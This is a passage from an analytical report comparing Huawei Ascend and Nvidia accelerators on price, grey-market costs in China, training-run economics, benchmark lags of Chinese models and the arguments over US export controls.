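950DT at $20,000: 2,000 trillion ÷ $20,000 = 100 billion

950DT at $37,300: 2,000 trillion ÷ $37,300 ≈ 54 billion

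At the new price, Nvidia's advantage is 6.3-fold. But 4-bit arithmetic favours the B300, which Nvidia designed largely for running models in that format, and most of the training calculations here use 16 bits. The table shows both formats and memory bandwidth. It assumes that the two 950s each run at half their 8-bit speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or 500 trillion operations per second. Huawei's specifications for its 64-chip cabinet imply slightly less per chip.

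| Accelerator | Price | 16-bit speed per dollar | 4-bit speed per dollar | Bandwidth per dollar (MB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 (US) | $40,000 | 56 | 338 | 200 |
| Ascend 950DT | $37,300 | 13 | 54 | 107 |
| Ascend 950PR | $12,000 | 42 | 167 | 133 |
| Ascend 910C | $16,400 | 46 | – | 195 |

*Speeds in billion operations per second per dollar.*

The B300 delivers 4.2 times as much 16-bit compute per dollar as the 950DT, but only about 1.2 times as much as the 910C. Epoch had found the B300 and 950DT level on bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 now offers almost twice as much. The 950DT is poor value because it has the same processor as the 950PR but costs three times as much, so buyers are paying mostly for its faster memory.

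The B300's price is also uncertain, and $40,000 may be too low. Reuters' sources put the American price of a server with eight B300s at about $550,000 in April, or $69,000 per chip, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. Listings in December were higher, at $96,000 to $150,000 per chip. These prices include the rest of the server and a dealer's margin, so a fairer comparison adds about $7,000 to each 950DT for its share of a Huawei system, a sum derived below. Nvidia's advantage in 4-bit arithmetic would then be two- to threefold at the December prices. The largest American buyers negotiate directly with suppliers, so the advantage they get is probably closer to the sixfold figure.

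### What Chinese buyers pay for Nvidia chips

Chinese developers can't buy a B300 at the American price. Smuggled servers cost more, and the difference has grown quickly.

| Date | Server with eight chips | Price in China (yuan) | Price in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | 3–3.5 million | about a third less |
| Late 2025 | B300 | 4 million | about $500,000 |
| April 2026 | B300 | 7 million | about $550,000 |
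| June 2026 | B300 | more than 8 million | about $400,000 |
| Early December 2026 | B300 | 22 million | $770,000–1.2 million |

The first row comes from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*, and the next two come from Reuters. The June figures are from Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. The December prices are from the South China Morning Post, which spoke to three resellers, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026). The American prices are less consistent because they cover different configurations and sellers, so the size of the premium is uncertain. Freedom Bunker reports Chinese prices of 2.5 to 4 times the US price, while Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026) describes a markup of five to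 six times on servers costing up to $3.4 million.

At 22 million yuan per server, each B300 costs 2.75 million yuan, 11 times as much as a 950DT. It does 6.75 times as much 4-bit arithmetic and 4.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic. A buyer in China therefore now gets about 1.6 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per yuan from the 950DT, and about 2.4 times as much 16-bit arithmetic. At the 15 million yuan per server that dealers asked a few months earlier, the two chips were nearly equal in 4-bit arithmetic per yuan, and in April the B300 was clearly the better value.

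People still pay these prices, which suggests that they highly value software and reliability. Some buy older chips instead. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that servers with the five-year-old A100 had tripled in price by June, to as much as $82,000.

Others rent servers, and in April a B300 server in China cost up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. At that rate, an owner who had paid 7 million yuan would recover the price in about three years. One reseller said that rents in China have risen by nearly 10% since mid-November. In the United States, the hourly rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19. Operators in South-East Asia have begun to sell chips they can no longer rent to Chinese customers. Freedom Bunker calculates that buying one server in China costs about as much as renting the same server in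 America for six years.

### The Grok 4 run on Ascend 950DTs

The worked example is the same as before, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. All speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic. The training-compute formula gives these numbers of chips at 40% utilisation:

GB200: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (2,500 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 58,000

950DT: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (500 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 289,000

Huawei has reported only 30% for its own large model, and at that level the developer needs 386,000 950DTs. Either number is large compared with Epoch AI's median forecast of 320,000 for all of 2026.

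At 250,000 yuan each, the 289,000 chips cost $10.8 billion and the 386,000 chips cost $14.4 billion. The 58,000 GB200s would cost $2.3 billion at Epoch's $40,000 per chip, or $2.5 billion at SemiAnalysis's price for complete racks.

The rest of the Huawei cluster's cost is harder to estimate. ChinaTalk prices a CloudMatrix 384 at about $8 million, or $20,800 per chip, at a time when a 910C cost about $13,400. The servers, optical links and switches therefore added about $7,400 per chip, and this estimate assumes the same amount for the 950DT. ChinaTalk assumes construction costs of $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States, and electricity prices of 6 and 9 cents per kilowatt-hour respectively. The table applies these figures to the two clusters at equal utilisation.

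| | 58,000 GB200s in the US | 289,000 950DTs in China |
|---|---|---|
| Site power | 145 MW | 565 MW |
| Accelerators | $2.5 billion (including servers) | $10.8 billion |
| Network, storage and other hardware | $0.6 billion | $2.1 billion (including servers) |
| Building and power equipment | $1.5 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Electricity for 100 days at full power | $0.03 billion | $0.08 billion |
| **Total** | **$4.6 billion** | **$16.4 billion** |

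The Huawei cluster costs 3.6 times as much at equal utilisation and 4.7 times as much ($21.9 billion) at 30% utilisation. Construction in China is cheaper per megawatt, but the site needs almost four times as many megawatts, so the building costs more than twice as much.

Developers keep a cluster for years, so a 100-day run uses up only part of its value. At Epoch AI's rates for annualising costs (24% a year for computing hardware and 13% for buildings), the run costs about $290 million on the GB200s and $1.05 billion on the 950DTs. At 30% utilisation, the 950DT run costs $1.4 billion. The American figure is consistent with *Sovereign by necessity?*, which says that training programmes for the 2026 frontier cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The Chinese figures assume American financing costs and leave out maintenance and taxes.

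Three of the inputs could change the result considerably. The first is the price of Nvidia's newest racks. Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* cites reports of $6–6.5 million for a rack of B300s, twice SemiAnalysis' price for a GB200 rack. About 64,000 B300s could do the run, and their racks would cost $5.4–5.8 billion at those prices. That is still about half the price of the 950DTs, excluding the servers for the 950DTs.

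The 950DT may also be slower than the official specifications in Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. If its 16-bit speed falls short by the same proportion as the 8-bit speed Huawei lists for its liquid-cooled cabinet, the run needs about 315,000 chips at 40% utilisation instead of 289,000.

The number format has an even larger effect. The 950DT is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so a developer who did all the work in that format would need 145,000 chips at 40% utilisation, or 193,000 at 30%. Some steps need greater precision, which reduces the gain. Blackwell chips are also twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so the ratio between the two clusters would hardly change.

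### ChinaTalk's smaller cost gap

ChinaTalk compares two 400-megawatt sites rather than two training runs and finds a much smaller difference. An American site holds 2,154 GB200 racks, which cost $5.6 billion. A Chinese site can power only 520 CloudMatrix systems, which cost $4.2 billion, because each draws about four times as much power as a GB200 rack. Construction, electricity and staff for three years bring the totals to about $10.4 billion for the American site and $6.9 billion for the Chinese one. The Chinese site does about half as much useful arithmetic by ChinaTalk's measure, so each unit of arithmetic costs only 1.3 times as much there.

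That measure probably makes CloudMatrix look better than it should. ChinaTalk assumes that training performs 200 operations per byte read from memory, so memory bandwidth determines the result and none of the systems reaches its peak speed. Pre-training uses each parameter many more times per read than this assumes. Measured by peak 16-bit speed, the Chinese site's arithmetic costs 1.7 times as much. ChinaTalk also uses the 910C at its old price, which is much better value than the 950DT. A reader commenting on the article objects that its figures imply $26 billion per gigawatt, well below the $40–60 billion that Nvidia's chief executive usually cites.

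The hardware for ChinaTalk's third case, a site full of licensed H200s, would cost $13.8 billion, assuming $450,000 per server of eight H200s. The site would come close to the American one in useful arithmetic. Dealers in China were asking 6 million yuan per server by late October, and at that price the hardware would cost about twice as much.

### Cheaper ways to use Ascends

A developer who only wants to pre-train a model doesn't need the 950DT's memory and can save most of the money. For the same run at 30% utilisation, the three Ascends compare as follows:

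| Accelerator | Chips needed | Cost of the chips | Epoch AI's forecast output for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | 386,000 | $14.4 billion | 320,000 |
| 950PR | 386,000 | $4.6 billion | 750,000 |
| 910C | 257,000 | $4.2 billion | 430,000 |

The 910C is the cheapest chip for this work, there are enough of them for one such run, and outsiders have the most experience with it. But it depends on the foreign memory stockpile, so a developer can't count on buying more in 2027. The 950PR has a more secure supply, but it would be slow at reinforcement learning, and nobody has publicly shown a frontier-scale training run on it.

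The $14.4 billion is therefore the price of a cluster that can handle every stage of training and then serve users, rather than the minimum for pre-training. If a developer ran half of the training operations on 950PRs and half on 950DTs, the chips would cost about $9.5 billion.

### Changing one input at a time

The base case generously assumes that one developer receives all 320,000 of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's forecast and trains on them at 30% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. The run takes 121 days. Chips are the binding constraint, because the developer has 66,000 fewer than it would need to finish in 100 days. Each row below changes one assumption.

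| Change | Chips the developer can use | Length of the run | What limits the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 320,000 | 121 days | Chips |
| The developer accepts a 200-day run | 193,000 needed | 200 days | Money |
| Memory supply doubles | 386,000 of 640,000 | 100 days | Money, then site power |
| Five buyers share the supply equally | 64,000 | 603 days | Chips |
| Half the chips serve users | 160,000 | 241 days | Chips |
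| No Chinese-made HBM arrives | 80,000 | 482 days | Chips |
| China admits the 600,000 H200s | 75,000 H200s | 195 days | The licence limit per buyer |

Doubling the length of the training run halves the number of chips to 193,000, well within the forecast. The developer would need $7.2 billion for the accelerators and about 380 megawatts of power. Money becomes the limit for all but the largest companies. The model would also arrive more than three months later, and a fault that forced the team to start again would waste twice as much time.

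**Doubled memory supply.** With enough memory for 640,000 950DTs, the developer could buy all 386,000 it needs and leave about 250,000 for others. Processor dies wouldn't be the limit, since the extra 320,000 chips would need only about 1,000 wafers a month by the yield estimates given earlier. The developer would still need $14.4 billion for the chips and a site with about 750 megawatts, more than Horinger will have after its expansion. The chips would also arrive slowly. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that SMIC's wafers take around eight months to become finished Ascends, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC.

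**Shared output** is the most realistic change and makes the largest difference. Huawei has to divide its chips among many customers and also wants to export some. Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?* summarises a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek's order for 160,000 950DTs could take more than a year to fill. At that rate, a developer would wait more than two years for 386,000. The largest training run on Chinese chips so far seems to have been much smaller than the example. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* reports that Meituan, a delivery company, said in June it had trained a model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

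**Chips kept for serving users.** If half of the 320,000 chips serve customers, the run takes eight months. Companies with popular products would find it hard to switch that half to training, even briefly, because their revenue depends on it. For a developer that already shares Huawei's output with four others, reserving half its chips for customers would stretch the run to more than three years.

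**Memory supply could fall short of the forecast.** Three quarters of the 320,000 chips depend on Chinese HBM that nobody was producing in volume in late November. Without it, only the 80,000 chips with smuggled memory remain, and that number is speculative. Bloomberg's report put 2026 output in the low hundreds of thousands, which is compatible with Epoch's forecast but also with a lower number.

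Finishing one run in 100 days would take 146,000 H200s at 40% utilisation. At Nvidia's reported price of $27,000 each, they would cost $3.9 billion, about a quarter of what the 950DTs would cost. Even if Beijing let all 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong into the mainland, the licence limit of 75,000 per customer would prevent any single developer from finishing in that time. Two customers could do it by pooling their chips, if regulators allowed it.

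Chips remain the limit in every case where the developer has to share Huawei's output or wait for Chinese memory. Electricity becomes a limit only after the supply of accelerators has grown considerably.

### Capital spending in the two countries

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion the year before, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware after the first-quarter results. At that rate, they would spend the price of the example's complete GB200 cluster in little more than two days, and that of the Huawei cluster at 30% utilisation, including its building, in 11 days.

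From the third quarter of 2026, these companies and Oracle were together on track to invest more than their operations brought in, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. They then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to cover the gap. *Sovereign by necessity?* suggests that power, capital and data may be replacing chip supply as the main limits on frontier computing. That is plausible for American developers but doesn't describe the position of Chinese ones.

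Spending in China has fallen short partly because too few chips were available. ChinaTalk reports that Tencent cut its capital spending by a quarter in one year for lack of chips. Huawei expects $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, with customers including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. That is less than 2% of what the four American companies plan to invest. Reuters puts the whole Chinese AI chip market at $50 billion. If buyers spent that much on chips and another $25 billion on buildings and power equipment, the total of $75 billion would be about a tenth of the American figure. The comparison is rough, because the American total includes projects other than AI and suppliers can't fully serve the $50 billion Chinese market.

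The largest Chinese companies could spend more if suppliers had more to sell. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered Nvidia graphics cards with a list price of $35 billion. That sum would buy about 940,000 950DTs at the September price, almost three times Epoch's forecast for the year. ByteDance has also turned to smaller suppliers. According to one of Reuters' sources, Iluvatar CoreX doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips in 2026 and diverted some that it had meant to use itself. Freedom Bunker reports that the big technology companies are now moving much of their 2027 chip budgets to Huawei and other Chinese designers.

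China's existing subsidies can do little to lower the cost of a single cluster. Halving the electricity bill would save the 386,000-chip cluster about $50 million over the 100-day run, while its accelerators cost $14.4 billion. A subsidy for buying chips would be worth far more to the developer that received it. But as long as Huawei can't make more chips, the subsidy would mainly affect which developer gets them and raise the price for the others.

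Smaller laboratories have much less money to bid for chips. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would cost about $6 billion at the September price, not counting servers and buildings, and the company is reportedly in talks to raise billions of dollars for its infrastructure.

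## What scarcity has done to Chinese AI models, and the dispute over the controls

Chinese developers train their models with far less computing power than their American competitors, yet the models trail by months rather than years. Supporters of export controls attribute this lag to the controls, while opponents think it's too small to justify them.

### How large the training runs are

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The last column gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one number.

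| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba (China) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
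| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot (China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Epoch marks the first three compute figures as speculative and the others as likely. For some newer Chinese models, anyone can do the calculation, because the developers publish the inputs. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), states that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token and learned from 33 trillion tokens in pre-training. At six operations per active parameter and token, that comes to:

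6 × 49 × 10⁹ × 33 × 10¹² ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

This is a seventh of the compute estimated for GPT-5 and about a fiftieth of that estimated for Grok 4. At 40% utilisation, 2,800 H100s could do this much training in 100 days. Even if DeepSeek reached only half that utilisation and post-training doubled the work, it would have needed about 11,000 H100s to finish in the same time. That is 0.4% of the 2.8 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies own or rent.

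A national shortage of chips therefore can't by itself explain why V4-Pro wasn't larger. But dozens of companies share the country's chips, and training is only one use for them. Blablová and Rahman note a warning from Baidu's chief executive that China has too many language models.

Chinese training runs are probably growing. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). If it uses the same share of its parameters per token as V4-Pro and was trained on as much text, its pre-training would have taken about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, still only a quarter of the GPT-5 estimate.

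Training compute is a poor predictor of the scores in the table. Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored lower. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 half a year later with about a ninetieth of the compute. The error ranges of the scores overlap and the Grok 4 figure is uncertain, but these uncertainties are unlikely to account for the whole difference.

### How far behind the models are

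Analysts usually measure the lag as the time since an American model first reached the same score. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI in April 2026, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. By this method, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a range of four to 14 months.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. Most of the best open models are Chinese. The average gap since January 2026 was four months, up from three in Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis. The gap was also eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By Epoch AI's count, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so eight points are worth about seven months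 of progress. The four-month and seven-month figures differ because scores rise in jumps, so a Chinese model can be only a few months behind one American release and much further behind the next.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finds a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its statistical model comes from school testing. Each AI model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is:

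p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(δ − θ))

Fitting this formula to all the results gives each model a single score. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are roughly 13 times higher. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, at the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, although DeepSeek estimated in its report that the model lagged by three to six months in reasoning.

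The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On one set of competition math problems, V4 Pro solved 97% and GPT-5.5 solved 100%. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished software test, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model for public tests, deliberately or not, and easy tests can't show much of a gap when both models score near the maximum. CAISI found the same pattern with another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished test. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

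Kimi K3 revived the argument in July 2026. It beat every American model in a human-preference ranking for front-end code, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated its release as overturning estimates that the US led by six to 12 months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, in a report summarised in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, which put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

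K3 did worse on harder tests. It solved about 39% of the research-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, while some American models came close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Even on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

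K3 clearly trailed the best American models in cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI asked it to write working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and the American models 28.5. These tests cover only one field, and the testers call them preliminary. An earlier UK AISI analysis had put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

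Most of this evidence fits a lag of four to eight months. The trend is less clear, since Epoch found that the gap for open models grew slightly, while UK AISI found that it shrank.

### What developers say about chips

McGuire writes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint, including in its December 2025 paper on V3.2. According to Blablová and Rahman, ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to run finished models on Huawei's chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Of the 130 Chinese language models in Blablová and Rahman's data, released between 2017 and 2024, more than 90% were trained on Western hardware. The first reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips, iFlytek's Spark 3.5, appeared only in January 2024.

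Developers who want more chips have a motive to complain about shortages, but their spending supports their claims. Tencent cut its investment because it lacked chips, and buyers in China were willing to pay several times the official price for H200s.

The prices of Chinese AI services are harder to reconcile with a chip shortage. A company that can't serve all its customers would normally charge more, but CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. Open weights may explain part of this, because other companies can run DeepSeek's models on their own hardware, and users don't have to wait for DeepSeek to get more chips. CAISI, for example, ran V4 on rented H200s and B200s.

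### Doing more with fewer chips

**Sparse models** save the most arithmetic. V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, uses 3% of its 1.6 trillion parameters to process each token. Training would take 33 times as many operations if it used them all. The true saving is smaller, because a conventional model of equal quality would have fewer parameters.

The operation count also leaves out the work of sending tokens to the right experts. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares small models that in theory need the same number of operations. Those with 4 experts took 1.17 times as many GPU-hours as conventional models, and those with 32 took 1.69 times as many. DeepSeek wrote a kernel that overlaps this communication with calculation, which should reduce the extra GPU time.

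A sparse model still has to store every parameter, including those that most tokens skip, so sparsity doesn't save memory. At half a byte per parameter, V4-Pro takes up 800 gigabytes. That fills more than eight 96-gigabyte Ascend 950DTs, before counting the memory needed for users' conversations. Developers who depend on Huawei therefore save processor time by using sparse models, but they still need the memory that Huawei finds hardest to get.

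DeepSeek's changes to attention save more memory than arithmetic. V4-Pro combines sparse attention with a compressed record of the earlier text. With a million tokens of text, it needs 10% of the memory that V3.2 needed for this record, and 27% of the arithmetic per new token. The memory left on a chip after loading the model's parameters can therefore hold about ten times as many conversations of that length.

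**Low-precision arithmetic** stores each number in fewer bits. DeepSeek adapted V4's expert parameters to four bits during post-training, which halves their size compared with eight bits. The smaller parameters don't yet speed up the calculation, because current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek estimates that future hardware could do this mixed multiplication a third more efficiently.

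**Distillation** means collecting a stronger model's answers and training another model to produce similar ones, so that the second model doesn't have to find good answers by trial and error. DeepSeek does this with its own models. It first trained separate models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

Distillation, which copies a competitor's model by training on its outputs, is more controversial. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* argues that distillation from Anthropic's Claude clearly contributed to K3's success but accounts for nowhere near all of it. It also cites an unofficial ECI estimate that put K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* gives most of the credit to Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and training tasks, and argues that the company competes with OpenAI and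 Anthropic on far fewer resources.

Distillation, which trains a model on a better model's answers, can help a developer narrow a gap, but it's a poor way to take the lead because someone else has to build and release the better model first. Distillation also means that some of the computing power behind a Chinese model may have been American, which a count of the developer's own chips leaves out.

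### Whether efficiency makes the controls pointless

CSIS expects China to look for algorithms that need much less computing power, which would make chip controls matter less. The usual reply is that American developers can use the same algorithms on more chips.

DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of their methods, so any advantage they gain from those methods is likely to be short. Suppose one laboratory has 10 units of computing power and another has 100, and the smaller one finds a method that triples what each unit achieves. It now has the equivalent of 30 units. Once it publishes the method and the larger laboratory adopts it, the larger one has the equivalent of 300, and the ratio is back to ten to one. A laboratory that kept its method secret could preserve the advantage for longer.

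The reply is convincing about who leads but much weaker about what a Chinese model can do, because the smaller laboratory in the example still has three times as much effective computing power as before. Efficient methods therefore bring China closer to any particular capability, such as automated cyberattacks, whatever American developers do. They weaken controls meant to deny China such a capability more than controls meant to preserve an American lead.

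### A gap of 25 times and a lag of months

Nvidia's output in 2026 is about 26 times Huawei's in computing power. A lag of only a few months beside so large a gap is the best evidence against the controls, but part of the contradiction disappears when one converts the gap into time. If the leader's effective computing power grows by a constant factor each year, a follower at a constant distance is behind by:

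lag in years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

Epoch estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. Methods also improve, and the follower can use today's methods to match a model that the leader built with last year's. The last column assumes that better methods triple the value of each operation every year, so combined growth is fifteenfold. The sixfold gap is the ratio of everyone else's 86% of the world's chips to China's 14%.

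| Gap in computing power | Lag from chips alone | Lag if methods also improve |
|---|---|---|
| 25 times (roughly Nvidia's 2026 output against Huawei's) | 24 months | 14 months |
| 6 times (stock of chips) | 14 months | 8 months |

The eight-month lag in the last cell is close to what CAISI measured. The match is partly luck, because the threefold improvement is an assumption and the calculation treats each side as a single developer. But the calculation shows that a lag of months isn't surprising if the stock of chips matters more than one year's production and methods spread quickly. Chinese companies have built up that stock over several years, largely with rented and smuggled American chips.

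Diminishing returns make the gap in ability look smaller than the gap in chips. Each doubling of training compute seems to add a similar amount to a model's score, so the leader gains less and less from each extra chip. Saturated tests hide some of that gain. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a 2.7% difference between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with PortBench, where one model scored almost twice as much as the other.

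American companies also use much of their advantage in chips to serve more customers and run more experiments, which capability tests don't measure. A country can be months behind in its best model but much further behind in how many people can use it.

The table also suggests that the lag could grow. If new production mattered more each year and China lost its rented chips, the relevant gap would grow from six times towards 25 times, and the lag from eight months towards 14 months. The latest comparisons, from July 2026, predate the rental rule and the end of Nvidia's licensed sales, so they don't measure the effect of either.

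### The case for strict controls

McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that computing power decides who builds the best models, that China can't soon make enough of it, and that the United States should therefore not sell China any more.

The evidence for McGuire's first premise is mixed. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American, as one would expect if computing power were decisive. But the comparison of Grok 4 with GPT-5 shows that a developer can waste a large advantage in training compute. McGuire also writes that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. If he is right, China's whole lag comes from chips, and America's advantage in computing power has so far given it a lead of about seven months. Epoch's comparison starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it can't show how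 much of that lead the controls caused.

The second premise is much better supported, because even doubling McGuire's figures would leave Huawei's output at a few percent of Nvidia's. By his calculation, Huawei would have to make a hundred times as many chips by 2027 to approach half of Nvidia's computing power. Blablová and Rahman agree that Chinese chips will stay at least a generation behind and that the cost will hold back Chinese developers for the rest of the decade.

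CSIS argues that how soon the gap matters depends less on national totals than on whether one Chinese laboratory can gather enough chips for a leading run. It thought China could do that for now by combining modified, smuggled and domestic chips, but not once a single model needed millions of them. The known Chinese runs are far smaller than that, which suggests that companies haven't pooled chips on this scale even though the national stock would allow it. Beijing could order companies to share, but they would then have to stop serving some customers.

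### The case against them

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the most prominent opponent of the export controls. He has said of Chinese competitors that "we're very, very close", and told President Trump in 2025 that continued exports were necessary for American leadership in AI, Blablová and Rahman report. Some of his claims are better supported than others.

One argument in the dispute is that the controls guarantee Huawei a market, which is largely true. Nvidia once had about 90% of the Chinese market, and TrendForce now expects Chinese chips to take nearly that share of high-end sales. Huawei can raise prices and still sell everything it makes. But having more customers doesn't get Huawei more memory or better lithography machines, so for now the protected market raises its income faster than its output.

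Another argument is that the controls speed up China's push for self-sufficiency. In its 2017 AI plan, five years before the chip controls, China's government named hardware as a weak point, so it would probably have subsidised domestic chips anyway. But the controls gave private companies a reason to join in. ByteDance and Alibaba had little need for Huawei's chips while they could buy Nvidia's best products, and their orders now pay for Chinese research. The effect is probably real, but it will take years to show in the number of advanced chips China makes. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory slow the same effort, so allowing chip sales while keeping those controls is at least a coherent position.

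Nvidia's loss of revenue is easier to measure. China provided 20–25% of its revenue before the controls, according to McGuire, and Huang put the cost of the 2025 H20 restrictions at $5.5 billion. As long as Nvidia can sell nearly all its new chips elsewhere, losing a Chinese sale costs it little, except for products such as the H20 that have few other buyers. Lost Chinese sales will cost it more if demand in other countries weakens.

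The controls' effect on influence abroad is harder to judge. Developers who write for Huawei's chips stop depending on Nvidia's software, and their open models may lead developers in other countries to do the same. But McGuire argues that chip exports would let Chinese cloud companies build large data centres abroad and compete with American cloud companies. In December 2025 he knew of no large AI data centre outside China that a Chinese company owned and operated. Withholding chips could therefore protect American cloud companies but hurt Nvidia.

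### Selling older chips

The Trump administration took a middle course by allowing sales of the H200. The older American chip is meant to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software and take orders away from Huawei, while American companies keep the newest products. McGuire writes that worry about Huawei as a competitor was part of the reason for the decision. Huang also favours continued sales within limits.

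The main objection is that the H200 is old only by American standards. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in one year than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had shared them equally, each company would have received 750,000 chips, enough for five clusters of the Grok 4 class. But the licences Washington granted limited each buyer to 75,000 Nvidia chips. Sales at that scale would help Chinese developers considerably without letting any one of them match the largest American sites.

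Dependence also requires the buyer's government to allow the purchases. McGuire had said China's earlier refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly" a negotiating tactic to get better chips, but Beijing then kept out most H200s, which are better. It may be holding out for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A simpler explanation is that it wants to protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, since it made an exception for training, where Chinese chips are weakest.

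Beijing's refusal is awkward for Huang as well, because lifting the American controls wouldn't by itself give Nvidia its old market back. Grey-market prices show that Chinese companies still want the chips, so the dependence that partial sales were meant to preserve still exists among developers. But Beijing decides what enters the country, and while it keeps the H200s in Hong Kong, Huawei has the protected market that the sales were supposed to take away.
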